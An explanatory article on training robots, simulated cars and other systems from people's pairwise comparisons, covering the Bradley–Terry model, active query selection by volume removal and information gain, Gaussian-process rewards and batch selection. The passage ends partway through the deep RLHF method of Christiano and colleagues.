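# Training robots, autonomous cars and other assistants from people's pairwise comparisons

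## What does it mean to train a machine from pairwise comparisons?

To train a machine from pairwise comparisons, a person looks at two examples of its behaviour and says which is better. A program fits a scoring formula to many such answers, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well under that formula. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, applied the method to simulated driving, household robots and a powered exoskeleton for the legs. A version of it also trains the large language models behind chatbots. The method suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write it down as a formula or perform it themselves.

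### A car merging into traffic

At any instant, a car joining a motorway from a slip road is in some state, which includes its own position and speed and those of the cars around it. It takes an action, such as braking or turning the wheel a little, and a moment later it is in a new state. The usual mathematical description of such a system, a Markov decision process, requires the state to contain everything that helps to predict the next one. A photograph of the motorway would not be enough, because it doesn't show how fast the other cars are going.

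A policy is the rule the car uses to pick its next action in each state, and it is now usually a neural network. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, such as ten seconds of merging. A short piece of a trajectory is called a segment.

A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour. It might add points at each moment for progress along the road and subtract points for being close to other cars. A trajectory's score is the sum of the points over all its moments. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial. The car drives, and the program adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function is poor, even a very good learning method will train the car to do the wrong thing.

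### Formulas, demonstrations and scores

Writing the formula by hand is harder than it looks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could work out the scores for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher score to the car that crashed.

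For example, a designer might give a car one point per metre travelled and subtract 100 for a collision (the figures are invented). A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip then earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while the parked car earns none, even though the reward and the penalty each look reasonable on their own.

Knox and colleagues also asked how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions would rate driving below staying parked. Even the strictest would still rate driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. All nine came from published research, so the finding does not describe cars on sale.

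The obvious fix is a much larger penalty for crashing. A designer can object that a car that is still learning really does drive dangerously, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stand still forever. Knox and colleagues accept that this problem exists but treat it as a matter of training procedure. Training can start from a better policy, or the penalty can rise gradually to its true value. In practice, all eight research teams that described their process to the reviewers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the resulting policy satisfied them. A reward tuned that way fits the situations in which someone happened to watch the car, and may not suit others.

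People can demonstrate a task instead of writing a formula for the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes recordings of people doing the task and searches for a reward function under which their behaviour would be close to the best possible. This works only if the behaviour really was close to the best possible, and Bıyık's thesis gives several reasons why it often is not. Robot arms with many joints are awkward to steer by remote control, and people have habits that do not match what they want. For example, the thesis cites work by Basu and colleagues, who suggest that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

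For some tasks, nobody can give a demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. A designer knows what the swarm should achieve together but not what each robot should do, and a person can hardly act as one robot among many.

A third option is to have people score behaviour with numbers. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, argued that such numbers are often arbitrary. They cite an earlier study of medical treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Any such number implies a rate at which other benefits would make up for the death, but nobody chose −60 with that rate in mind. Similarly, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is unclear by how much. Chess commentators mark moves as good, dubious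 or blunders, which is useful even though these labels do not translate into a percentage of games won.

A comparison requires less of a person than any of these. The person sees two merges and says which was better. Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to score trajectories consistently, but that judging one as better than another is "sometimes easy". It is harder when the two merges are nearly identical.

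The drawback is that each answer carries little information. If the car acts ten times a second, a ten-second demonstration shows a hundred actions, each in its situation. A comparison of two ten-second merges gives one choice between two options, which is at most one bit. Bıyık therefore warns in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025) that robots may need many more rounds of comparisons than of demonstrations, which is itself a burden on the user. Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. In one user study in the 2022 thesis, a robot began with demonstrations and then refined its estimate with comparisons. People rated its performance higher than that of a robot trained on demonstrations alone, and they preferred this way of training it, but the study found no evidence that they thought it easier.

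### From answers to a reward function

Researchers differ in what they ask people to compare. Akrour and colleagues had the expert rank a whole demonstration against earlier ones. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used pairs of short clips, some only ten time steps long. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, so any difference between them comes from the driving and not from heavier traffic in one clip. A pair shown to a person for comparison is called a query, whatever its length.

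To learn from the answers, a program needs an assumption about how answers depend on reward. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A and R(B) for that of B. The model then states:

P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(B) gives an equivalent form:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

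The second form is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so only the difference matters. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A difference of 1 in B's favour raises it to 0.73, a difference of 2 to 0.88 and a difference of 4 to 0.98. The model thus allows for mistakes and makes them most likely when the two behaviours are nearly equally good.

The true rewards are unknown, so the program works with an estimate, the reward model, and adjusts it until it predicts the answers well. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is:

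loss = −[y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A)]

Here log is the natural logarithm and y records the person's answer. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) uses the usual coding, in which y is 1 if the person chooses the first clip, 0 if they choose the second and 0.5 if the two seem equal. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the total loss over all comparisons.

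### The calculation for two merges

Suppose the reward model uses only two features of a merge, the car's speed and its distance from the next car, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The current estimate gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 2. Merge A was fast and close to the next car, with features (0.8, 0.3). Merge B was slower and left more room, with features (0.4, 0.7).

R(A) = 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4

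R(B) = 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.8

The difference is 0.4 in favour of B, and the logistic function converts it into a probability of 0.60 that the person prefers B. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. If the person chooses A, which the model gave a probability of 0.40, the loss is 0.91.

The program now moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The size of the move is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer, so a surprising answer changes the weights more. With a step size of 1, choosing B changes the weights from (1, 2) to about (0.84, 2.16), and the predicted probability of B rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Choosing A changes them to about (1.24, 1.76), and the probability of B falls only to 0.55.

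This pair also cannot show whether distance matters twice as much as speed or only slightly more, however often the person repeats the answer. B is slower than A by 0.4 and roomier by the same amount, so the difference in reward is 0.4 × (distance weight − speed weight). A speed weight of 1 and a distance weight of 2 therefore predict the same answer as weights of 11 and 12. To tell them apart, the program needs a pair with a different trade-off, such as one where a merge gains a little speed but gives up a lot of distance.

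Many systems keep a probability for every possible set of weights, rather than settling on one set, and update it after each answer by Bayes' rule. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability of the answer under those weights. This gives both an estimate of the weights and a measure of its uncertainty. Bıyık's thesis notes that the calculation becomes impractical when the reward model has very many parameters, as a deep neural network does. Systems with such networks usually compute a single best estimate instead.

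Once the reward model is good enough, the car learns to merge through reinforcement learning. It practises, usually in a simulator, and gets its rewards from the fitted model instead of a hand-written formula.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's total reward doesn't change it. If we added 100 to both rewards, making R(A) 101.4 and R(B) 101.8, the person would still choose B with probability 0.60. A reward of 1.8 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another trajectory's reward.

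Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total reward is harmless for reinforcement learning, since it doesn't change how the trajectories rank. But adding a constant at every moment can change what a car learns, because drives in training differ in length. If all the clips last ten seconds, an extra point per second adds ten points to both sides of every comparison, so people's answers can't reveal it. In training, that extra point lets a car gain by dawdling on the slip road. If a point is subtracted each second instead, the car gains by finishing early, even by crashing if a crash ends the drive. Designers have to prevent this by other means, such as fixing the length of every drive or showing people clips of different lengths.

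The scale of the reward is open too. Bıyık's thesis writes the choice model with a coefficient, β, that multiplies the reward:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows they pick the one with the higher reward more reliably. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. Weights of 1 and 2 with a careful judge therefore fit the answers as well as weights of 10 and 20 with a careless one, so the program has to assume either a value for β or a scale for the rewards. The plain Bradley–Terry formula implicitly sets β to 1.

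Given that choice, the amount of disagreement shows how strong the preference is. If people choose B over A 60 per cent of the time, the estimated difference between them is 0.4; at 90 per cent it is 2.2. This assumes that people waver in proportion to how close the options are, and real errors may not follow that pattern. The method also fails for a person who never wavers. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without limit unless the designer adds a term that penalises large weights.

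Another choice model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, adds a normally distributed random error to the value of each option and assumes that the person picks the option with the larger result. Wilson and colleagues also used normally distributed errors. Fürnkranz's group objected to any model that gives each trajectory one number, as both choice models do, because it implies that all trajectories can be ranked. Their framework allows two trajectories to be incomparable, as when one medical treatment is better on one criterion and worse on another. This describes some decisions more accurately, but it makes policies considerably harder to compare, because the program can no longer simply average their rewards. Most later work still gives each trajectory a single number.

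### From statistics to robots

The statistical model was in use long before anyone trained machines with it. Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s as a way of rating players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula in different units, with a reward difference of 0.4 equal to about 70 points. These uses involve a fixed list of players or products, each with its own strength. But a car can merge in endless ways, and people will never compare nearly all of them, so a reward model has to rely on features that carry over from one merge to the next.

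Akrour's group described one of the first complete training loops in 2011. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program learns a score from the rankings, and a search proposes a new policy that scores well and differs from what the expert has already seen. The group aimed to use a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings in total. The robot's only information about its surroundings came from its own sensor and motor readings, so the program sorted those readings into clusters and described each demonstration by the share of time it spent in each cluster. To fit the score, the program required the better demonstration to outscore the worse one by a set margin and penalized any shortfall, rather than using the Bradley–Terry model. The group tested the method on a robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots learning to move in step.

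A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved how the program picks the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems, getting an underpowered car out of a valley and managing a course of cancer treatment. The same group later tried the approach on a small physical robot, the e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

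Also in 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a program to rank the available actions in each situation. That same year, Wilson and colleagues inferred the target policy directly, without a reward function, by asking which of two clips looked more like that policy. On one of their four simulated tasks, swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, 25 randomly chosen queries were enough.

No person answered the queries in either paper. Fürnkranz's group computed the preferences from known numerical utilities, and Wilson's wrote a program that compared the clips with a good policy and answered with some random error. Such substitutes for human answers are called synthetic labels. The experiments therefore show that preferences alone contain enough information to train a policy, but they don't test how well people supply those preferences. The policies were also small, with 12 to 100 adjustable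 numbers in Wilson's tests. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017.

Bıyık's 2025 article treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the more recent name for the whole field. In its narrower sense, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human judgements and then training a policy to score well on it. This narrower sense excludes methods like Wilson's, which have no reward model.

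Systems also differ in when the comparisons arrive. In offline preference learning, the program learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. In online preference learning, it collects comparisons of the system's current behaviour and updates as the answers come in, as Akrour's robots did. A car that learns offline from clips of cautious merges may begin to merge aggressively during training, and it will have no comparisons showing whether people consider that better or worse.

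## How does the system choose which two behaviours to show?

In active learning, the program chooses its own questions, looking for those whose answers should give it the most information. This choice matters because each answer carries at most one bit. Telling 1,000 equally likely reward functions apart therefore takes at least ten answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and the person never makes a mistake. Real questions narrow the candidates more slowly, and badly chosen ones reveal almost nothing. For example, if one merge is faster than the other and also leaves more room between cars, nearly everyone will pick it, whether they care mostly about speed or mostly about distance.

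### Asking and updating

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a version of active learning for driving that later researchers extended and criticised. They assume that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of features like the one in the merging example:

R(A) = w · Φ(A)

Here Φ(A) lists the features of trajectory A, added up over the whole trajectory, and w lists their weights. With ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) for the difference in features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

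P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

The program starts by treating all weights up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. It then repeatedly draws a sample of weights from its current distribution, uses the sample to pick a query, shows the two trajectories to the person, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

The program works with a sample because the distribution has no convenient formula after a few answers. Sadigh (2017) draws the sample with a Metropolis algorithm in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis that describes the method in more detail. The algorithm proposes a small random step from the current weights. It always accepts a step to more probable weights, and it accepts a step to less probable ones with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the current weights' probability. It uses only that ratio, so the program doesn't have to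 add up the probability of all possible weights.

Suppose the sample contains just four sets of weights for the merging car, all equally likely. The program considers showing the two merges from the earlier example, the fast, close A and the slower, roomier B, whose features differ by (0.4, −0.4). This is what happens if the person picks B:

| Speed weight | Distance weight | Predicted chance of A | Probability before | Probability after |
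|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.23 | 25% | 38% |

The answer makes a high distance weight more likely but rules nothing out, since the person may have made a mistake. The system uses the new probabilities to choose the next query.

### Volume removal

Sadigh's group picked the query using a rule called volume removal. The volume is the total probability that remains after an answer, before the program rescales it to 100 per cent. In the table, picking B multiplies the four probabilities by 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77. This leaves a total of 0.5, so the answer removes half the volume.

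The program has to choose the query before it knows the answer. It therefore calculates how much volume each answer would remove, takes the smaller amount, and looks for the query that makes this amount as large as possible:

maximize over queries: min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

E stands for the average over the current distribution of weights. For the query in the table, both amounts are 0.5. In another pair, A is better by 0.4 on both features, and all four sets of weights give A a probability of 0.88. Picking A would remove only 0.12, so the program chooses the first query.

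The two averages are the program's predicted probabilities of B and of A. Volume removal therefore amounts to choosing the query for which these probabilities are closest to fifty-fifty.

Sadigh's program builds each pair of trajectories without needing a library of clips. A numerical optimizer adjusts the cars' starting positions, the other car's movements and the two sequences of steering and pedal inputs until the score stops rising. Both trajectories start from the same scene. The program can construct scenes that recordings of ordinary traffic hardly ever contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

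Sadigh tested this in a driving simulator with five features: distance from the road's edge, position in the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to another car. A simulated person with known weights answered the queries. Sadigh measured success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the program's weights and the true ones. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the weights have the right proportions.

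The full method did better than two simpler baselines. The first picked a scene at random, drew two sets of weights from the current distribution and showed the best trajectory for each. The second used volume removal but searched a ready-made set of queries instead of constructing new ones. The test statistic was much larger against the first baseline (122) than against the second (35). Both tests had the same number of paired measurements, so choosing the queries well seems to have made a more consistent difference than constructing them from scratch.

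In a further test, the program only had to choose a difference in features, without finding trajectories that produce it. Picking one from a ready-made set worked as well as constructing one. Construction had helped with trajectories because the space of possible trajectories is far larger than a space of five features.

In a small usability study, each person answered ten queries. The program started everyone from the same reference distribution rather than with no information about their preferences. People then rated driving based on their learned weights and on two altered versions of those weights, and they tended to prefer the learned version. But most people ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can fit a car to an individual. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed,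 since ten answers provide at most ten bits of information.

Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the program chooses the best single query each time. The thesis proves that this method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries. For example, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so 60 queries chosen one by one remove at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best 20. The proof assumes that people err as the choice model predicts, and it ignores errors from sampling and from the optimizer.

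### Why two identical trajectories score best

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the volume-removal score. If A and B are the same trajectory, the difference in their features is zero, so every set of weights predicts each answer with probability 0.5. Either answer therefore removes half the volume, which is the highest possible score. But the system learns nothing, because the answer multiplies the probability of every set of weights by 0.5, and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

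The guarantee about volume is therefore weaker than it sounds. A program could satisfy it by showing identical pairs forever.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to a weak optimizer, which usually gets stuck on a pair that scores below the best by the formula but is more useful. Another reason may be the simpler function that Sadigh's thesis uses in place of the logistic function to speed up sampling, which is min(1, exp(w · ψ)) when the person picks A. If a program also scored queries with that function, an identical pair would remove no volume, because ψ is 0 and exp(0) is 1.

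Nearly identical pairs are also a problem. The 2019 paper gives the example of a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would split the range in half by offering a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The person's choice would settle whether the best speed is above or below 5 if they could see the difference, but real people can't.

### Information gain

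Bıyık and colleagues proposed to choose the query with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

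Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term in the information gain measures how uncertain the person's answer is, given the program's current estimate of their weights. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, and it is large when the person finds the choice hard. A good query therefore has an answer that is hard to predict from the current estimate but easy for the person to give.

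For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. Suppose instead that half the possible weights favour A with probability 0.95 and the other half favour B with probability 0.95. The overall prediction is still fifty-fifty, so the first term is 1 bit. But a person with any particular weights would be nearly sure which to choose, so the second term is only 0.29 bits. The gain is therefore 0.71 bits, although volume removal gives this query the same score as the identical pair.

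The query in the table gains only about 0.12 bits, because even the most extreme weights predict the answer with a probability of 0.77. Doubling the difference in both features, so that one merge is much faster and the other much roomier, would raise the gain to 0.35 bits. The pair in which A is better on both features gains nothing in this example, because all four sets of weights give the same prediction.

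The two rules take about the same amount of computing. Bıyık and colleagues compared them on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, and the program learned faster with information gain on every task. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random queries. Volume removal had therefore made the questions harder than random ones.

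Those simulated people answered according to the same kind of choice model that the program used to select its questions, and this match favours information gain. The user study is a better test. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and about a simulated robot that hits a falling object towards two baskets. Twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, reaching past obstacles. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them.

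People rated the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulations. After each simulated task, they compared the trajectories learned with each rule and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the real robot out of this comparison because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

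Before the questions, the researchers had participants rank the features by importance to make their answers consistent. People who have not thought about their priorities may answer less reliably. The method also depends on the choice model to predict which questions are easy, and the researchers suggest fitting that model to each user.

### Ties and stopping

Another way to handle hard questions is to let people say that the two behaviours are about equal. The 2019 paper adds a number δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

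P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

At δ = 1, a person who sees two equally good behaviours calls them "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. If the rewards differ by 4, the share falls to 4 per cent. With δ = 0, the tie option disappears and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

The extra option helps volume removal considerably, because identical trajectories no longer get the best score. *Asking Easy Questions* still found that information gain was faster in its simulations, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reported the same result with and without the option.

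Information gain also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a cost for each query, in the same units as the gain, to reflect the person's time or the difficulty of the question. The program picks the query with the largest gain minus cost and stops when that difference is negative. If every query costs 0.1 bits, for instance, the program stops once every available query has a gain below 0.1 bits. The theorem shows that this is the best time to stop for a program that picks queries one at a time by this rule, but the designer still has to decide how many bits a person's time is worth.

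Researchers have proposed other rules. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes one that limits regret and suits designers who need only the best behaviour, not the whole reward function.

### Rewards that are not linear

A well-chosen query cannot make up for a reward model that cannot represent what people want. With a linear reward, more of a feature is always better or always worse. If speed is a feature, the best speed is either the highest or the lowest available, unless another feature counteracts this. A designer can add a feature for closeness to an ideal speed, but must know that speed in advance.

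Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, dropped the linear assumption. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. It gives every trajectory an estimated reward and an uncertainty, and it assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. In its basic form, the assumed covariance between the rewards of two trajectories is:

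k(A, B) = exp(−θ · ‖Φ(A) − Φ(B)‖²)

The double bars denote the distance between the two lists of features, and θ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. If a person prefers a gentle golf shot to a hard one, the estimated reward rises for shots like the gentle one and falls for shots like the hard one. Estimates for very different shots hardly change. Since comparisons show only differences in reward, the researchers fix the reward of one arbitrary reference point at zero.

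The program again chooses queries by information gain, but this is harder to calculate with a Gaussian process than with a linear reward. With a linear reward, the same sample of weights can be used for every possible query. A Gaussian process would need many new samples for each trajectory, so the researchers derived an approximate formula that uses only the estimated rewards, their variances and their covariance.

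Ten people took part in a test of the method with a Fetch robot playing a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot did not know where the targets were, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward can favour hard or soft shots, and shots to the left or right, but it can never make a target near the middle the best one.

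Each person answered 15 queries for each of three methods, plus five random queries that served as a test. They then gave a rating from 1 to 9 to the shot each method had learned.

| Reward model and queries | Correct predictions on the test | Mean rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |

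The Gaussian process with chosen queries was significantly better than either alternative on both measures. People gave the Gaussian process with random queries a higher average rating than the linear model with chosen queries. On this task, using a suitable form of reward seems to have mattered more than choosing the questions well. But the task was designed to be hard for a linear reward, and the test had only five questions per person.

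In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up. The measured benefit of choosing queries also depended on the test set. Random control inputs mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car moving back and forth. If the test set contained many of these, random queries could look as good as chosen ones or better, because they had trained the model on the same kind of behaviour. The researchers therefore chose a varied test set.

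The extra flexibility makes the computation harder. The exact update after an answer has no simple formula, so the program approximates it. It also works with a matrix that gains two rows and two columns with every comparison. The researchers assume a small number of features and report that the computation becomes heavy when there are many. People still have to design those features, but they no longer need to tune them as carefully.

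### Fewer queries or faster queries

Well-chosen queries can reduce the number of answers a person has to give but still waste their time, because they have to wait while the computer prepares each query. In an earlier study by Palan and colleagues of the one-at-a-time method, participants complained about its speed.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured the delay in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Constructing one driving query took 79.2 seconds on average, but selecting ten queries at once cut the average to about 5.5 seconds per query. At those rates, 150 queries take about 14 minutes of computing instead of 3.3 hours. For a simulated swimming robot, the time per query fell from 189 seconds to about 4.

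Choosing queries in batches makes them less informative, because the program chooses the tenth query in a batch before it has the answers to the first nine. Larger batches therefore save more computing but need more answers in total. Batches also let several people who share the same preferences answer different queries at the same time.

To select a batch of ten pairs, the program generates 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random control inputs, scores each pair on its own and keeps the best 200. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten among those 200, too many to check, so Bıyık and Sadigh tried four shortcuts.

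Greedy selection takes the ten pairs with the highest scores. These pairs are often nearly identical, so once the person has answered one, the others add little information. The program can measure this overlap by the distance between the pairs' values of ψ, because two pairs with the same difference in features give the same information about the weights.

Medoid selection sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters by that distance and takes the middle pair, or medoid, from each. A medoid is always one of the candidates, whereas an average of the cluster might not correspond to any pair of trajectories the car can drive. A variant called boundary medoids first discards every candidate except those on the outer edge of the group, which spreads the selected queries further apart.

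To keep the selection diverse, successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs among the 200 and removes the one with the lower score. It repeats this until ten pairs remain.

On an abstract test system, successive elimination performed best of the four on average and greedy selection worst. The one-at-a-time method learned more from each answer than any of the four, but it did poorly on two other simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and hitting an object into a basket. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimizer got stuck on weak queries in those tasks, which searching a large ready-made set avoids.

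The theoretical guarantee is weaker when queries are chosen in batches. With greedy selection or successive elimination, the program may need b · ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best strategy, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and a target of 95 per cent, that is 30 times as many. This bound is pessimistic because the proof counts only the best query in each batch and assumes the other nine remove no volume.

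### The batch method with people

Bıyık and Sadigh then asked ten people to answer 150 driving queries each, in batches chosen by successive elimination. The researchers judged by eye that the reward learned after about 70 queries produced safe and sensible driving in the scene they used, where the car's speed was fixed and the program chose only the steering. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many answers another method would have needed.

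Eight people ended up with similar weights that matched ordinary driving. The other two had unusual views on collisions. The first preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. The program's estimates of these two people's weights were also less certain.

The same ten people answered another 150 queries about the robot with two baskets, and they could choose either basket as the target. Their preferences differed more. Three favoured the nearer basket. Some who favoured the farther one preferred a throw that went too far to one that landed in the wrong basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the right one. About 100 queries were enough for a reasonable result. The method can learn different rewards for different people when the task allows them, which the driving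 task hardly did.

### How fair was the timing comparison?

The one-at-a-time method built each query by searching a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch methods chose from pairs generated beforehand. Part of the reported speed-up may therefore come from generating the pairs in advance rather than from batching.

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this but argue that batches would still be faster, because the slow sampling of weights runs only once per batch, while the one-at-a-time method repeats it after every answer. Their tests with different batch sizes support this argument, but the published times do not separate the two effects. The 14-fold speed-up for driving is therefore best read as a comparison of two complete systems.

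*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) repeated the measurements with information gain in place of volume removal. Choosing a driving query took 36.4 seconds when queries were chosen one at a time and about 3 seconds per query in a batch, a ratio similar to the earlier one. The paper repeats the caveat about the comparison.

### Balancing information and diversity

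The 2024 paper also introduced a better way to choose a batch, based on a determinantal point process. This is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ from one another. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a score q for its information gain and each pair of queries a similarity S, which is 1 for queries with the same ψ and approaches 0 as they grow apart. In the simplest setting, a batch of two queries then has a probability proportional to:

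q₁² · q₂² · (1 − S²)

A batch containing two copies of the same query has probability zero, however informative that query is. Suppose two queries each score 0.5 for informativeness and have a similarity of 0.9. The formula gives 0.012 for this batch. Replacing the second query with one that scores only 0.4 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the first gives 0.038, so the new batch is about three times as probable even though one of its queries is less informative.

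For larger batches, the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities replaces this formula. Finding the most probable batch exactly is again intractable, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the query that increases the determinant most.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, this method learned faster than the four shortcuts on four of five tasks, but successive elimination did better on the spacecraft landing task. The new method also made more progress in the first four minutes, counting computing time, than random queries or the one-at-a-time method.

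The simulated people in these tests never made mistakes. The paper's only study with real people, the earlier one with ten participants, used successive elimination and volume removal, so it provides no evidence about how the new method handles human error. The researchers also kept the batch size fixed at ten. They suggest starting with smaller batches, because the program learns most from early answers and gains more by adapting to them quickly.

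All of these batch methods rely on a short list of hand-designed features. Programs that learn the reward with deep neural networks often use a rougher measure of uncertainty. For example, one option in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) is to pick the pair of recorded clips for which the predictions of several networks differ most.

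## How do comparisons train a deep neural network to act?

A deep neural network can learn a reward directly from joint positions or screen images, so nobody has to list the relevant features first. But a network may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game well, and no person could judge all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained two kinds of network, a policy and a reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model scored all of it. Most later methods either keep this design or try to remove part of it.

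### Three processes side by side

In the first process, the policy acts in a simulator, the current reward model scores each moment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. Meanwhile, a second process takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from these runs and sends them to a person to compare. A third process refits the reward model to the person's answers and passes the new version back to the first.

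The three processes run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy trains. Christiano's group therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which make an action more likely if it has recently led to high scores. Other researchers had already used these algorithms successfully with changing rewards.

The person can choose either clip, call them equal or say they can't tell. If they can't tell, the program discards the pair. Unlike in Wilson's experiments, the two clips usually start from different situations, because the researchers did not assume they could reset the simulator to any state. This makes the answers harder to interpret, since a clip may look good only because it started from a good situation. The instructions for the Atari games told people to ignore how the player got into its situation and to judge only what happened in the clip.

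The reward network scores each moment of a clip, and the program adds up the scores. As with simpler reward models, the program then trains the network to predict people's answers from the clips' totals, using the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.

### Mistakes, scale and the choice of clips

The reward model consists of three networks, and the policy trains on the average of the rewards they predict. Each network learns from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The program also holds back about 37 per cent of the answers from each network as a test. If the network predicts these much worse than the answers it trained on, the program increases the penalty on large weights.

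People sometimes press the wrong key, however clear the choice. The plain Bradley–Terry model treats such slips as almost impossible when the rewards are far apart. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random:

P(person picks B) = 0.9 × P(B preferred to A) + 0.05

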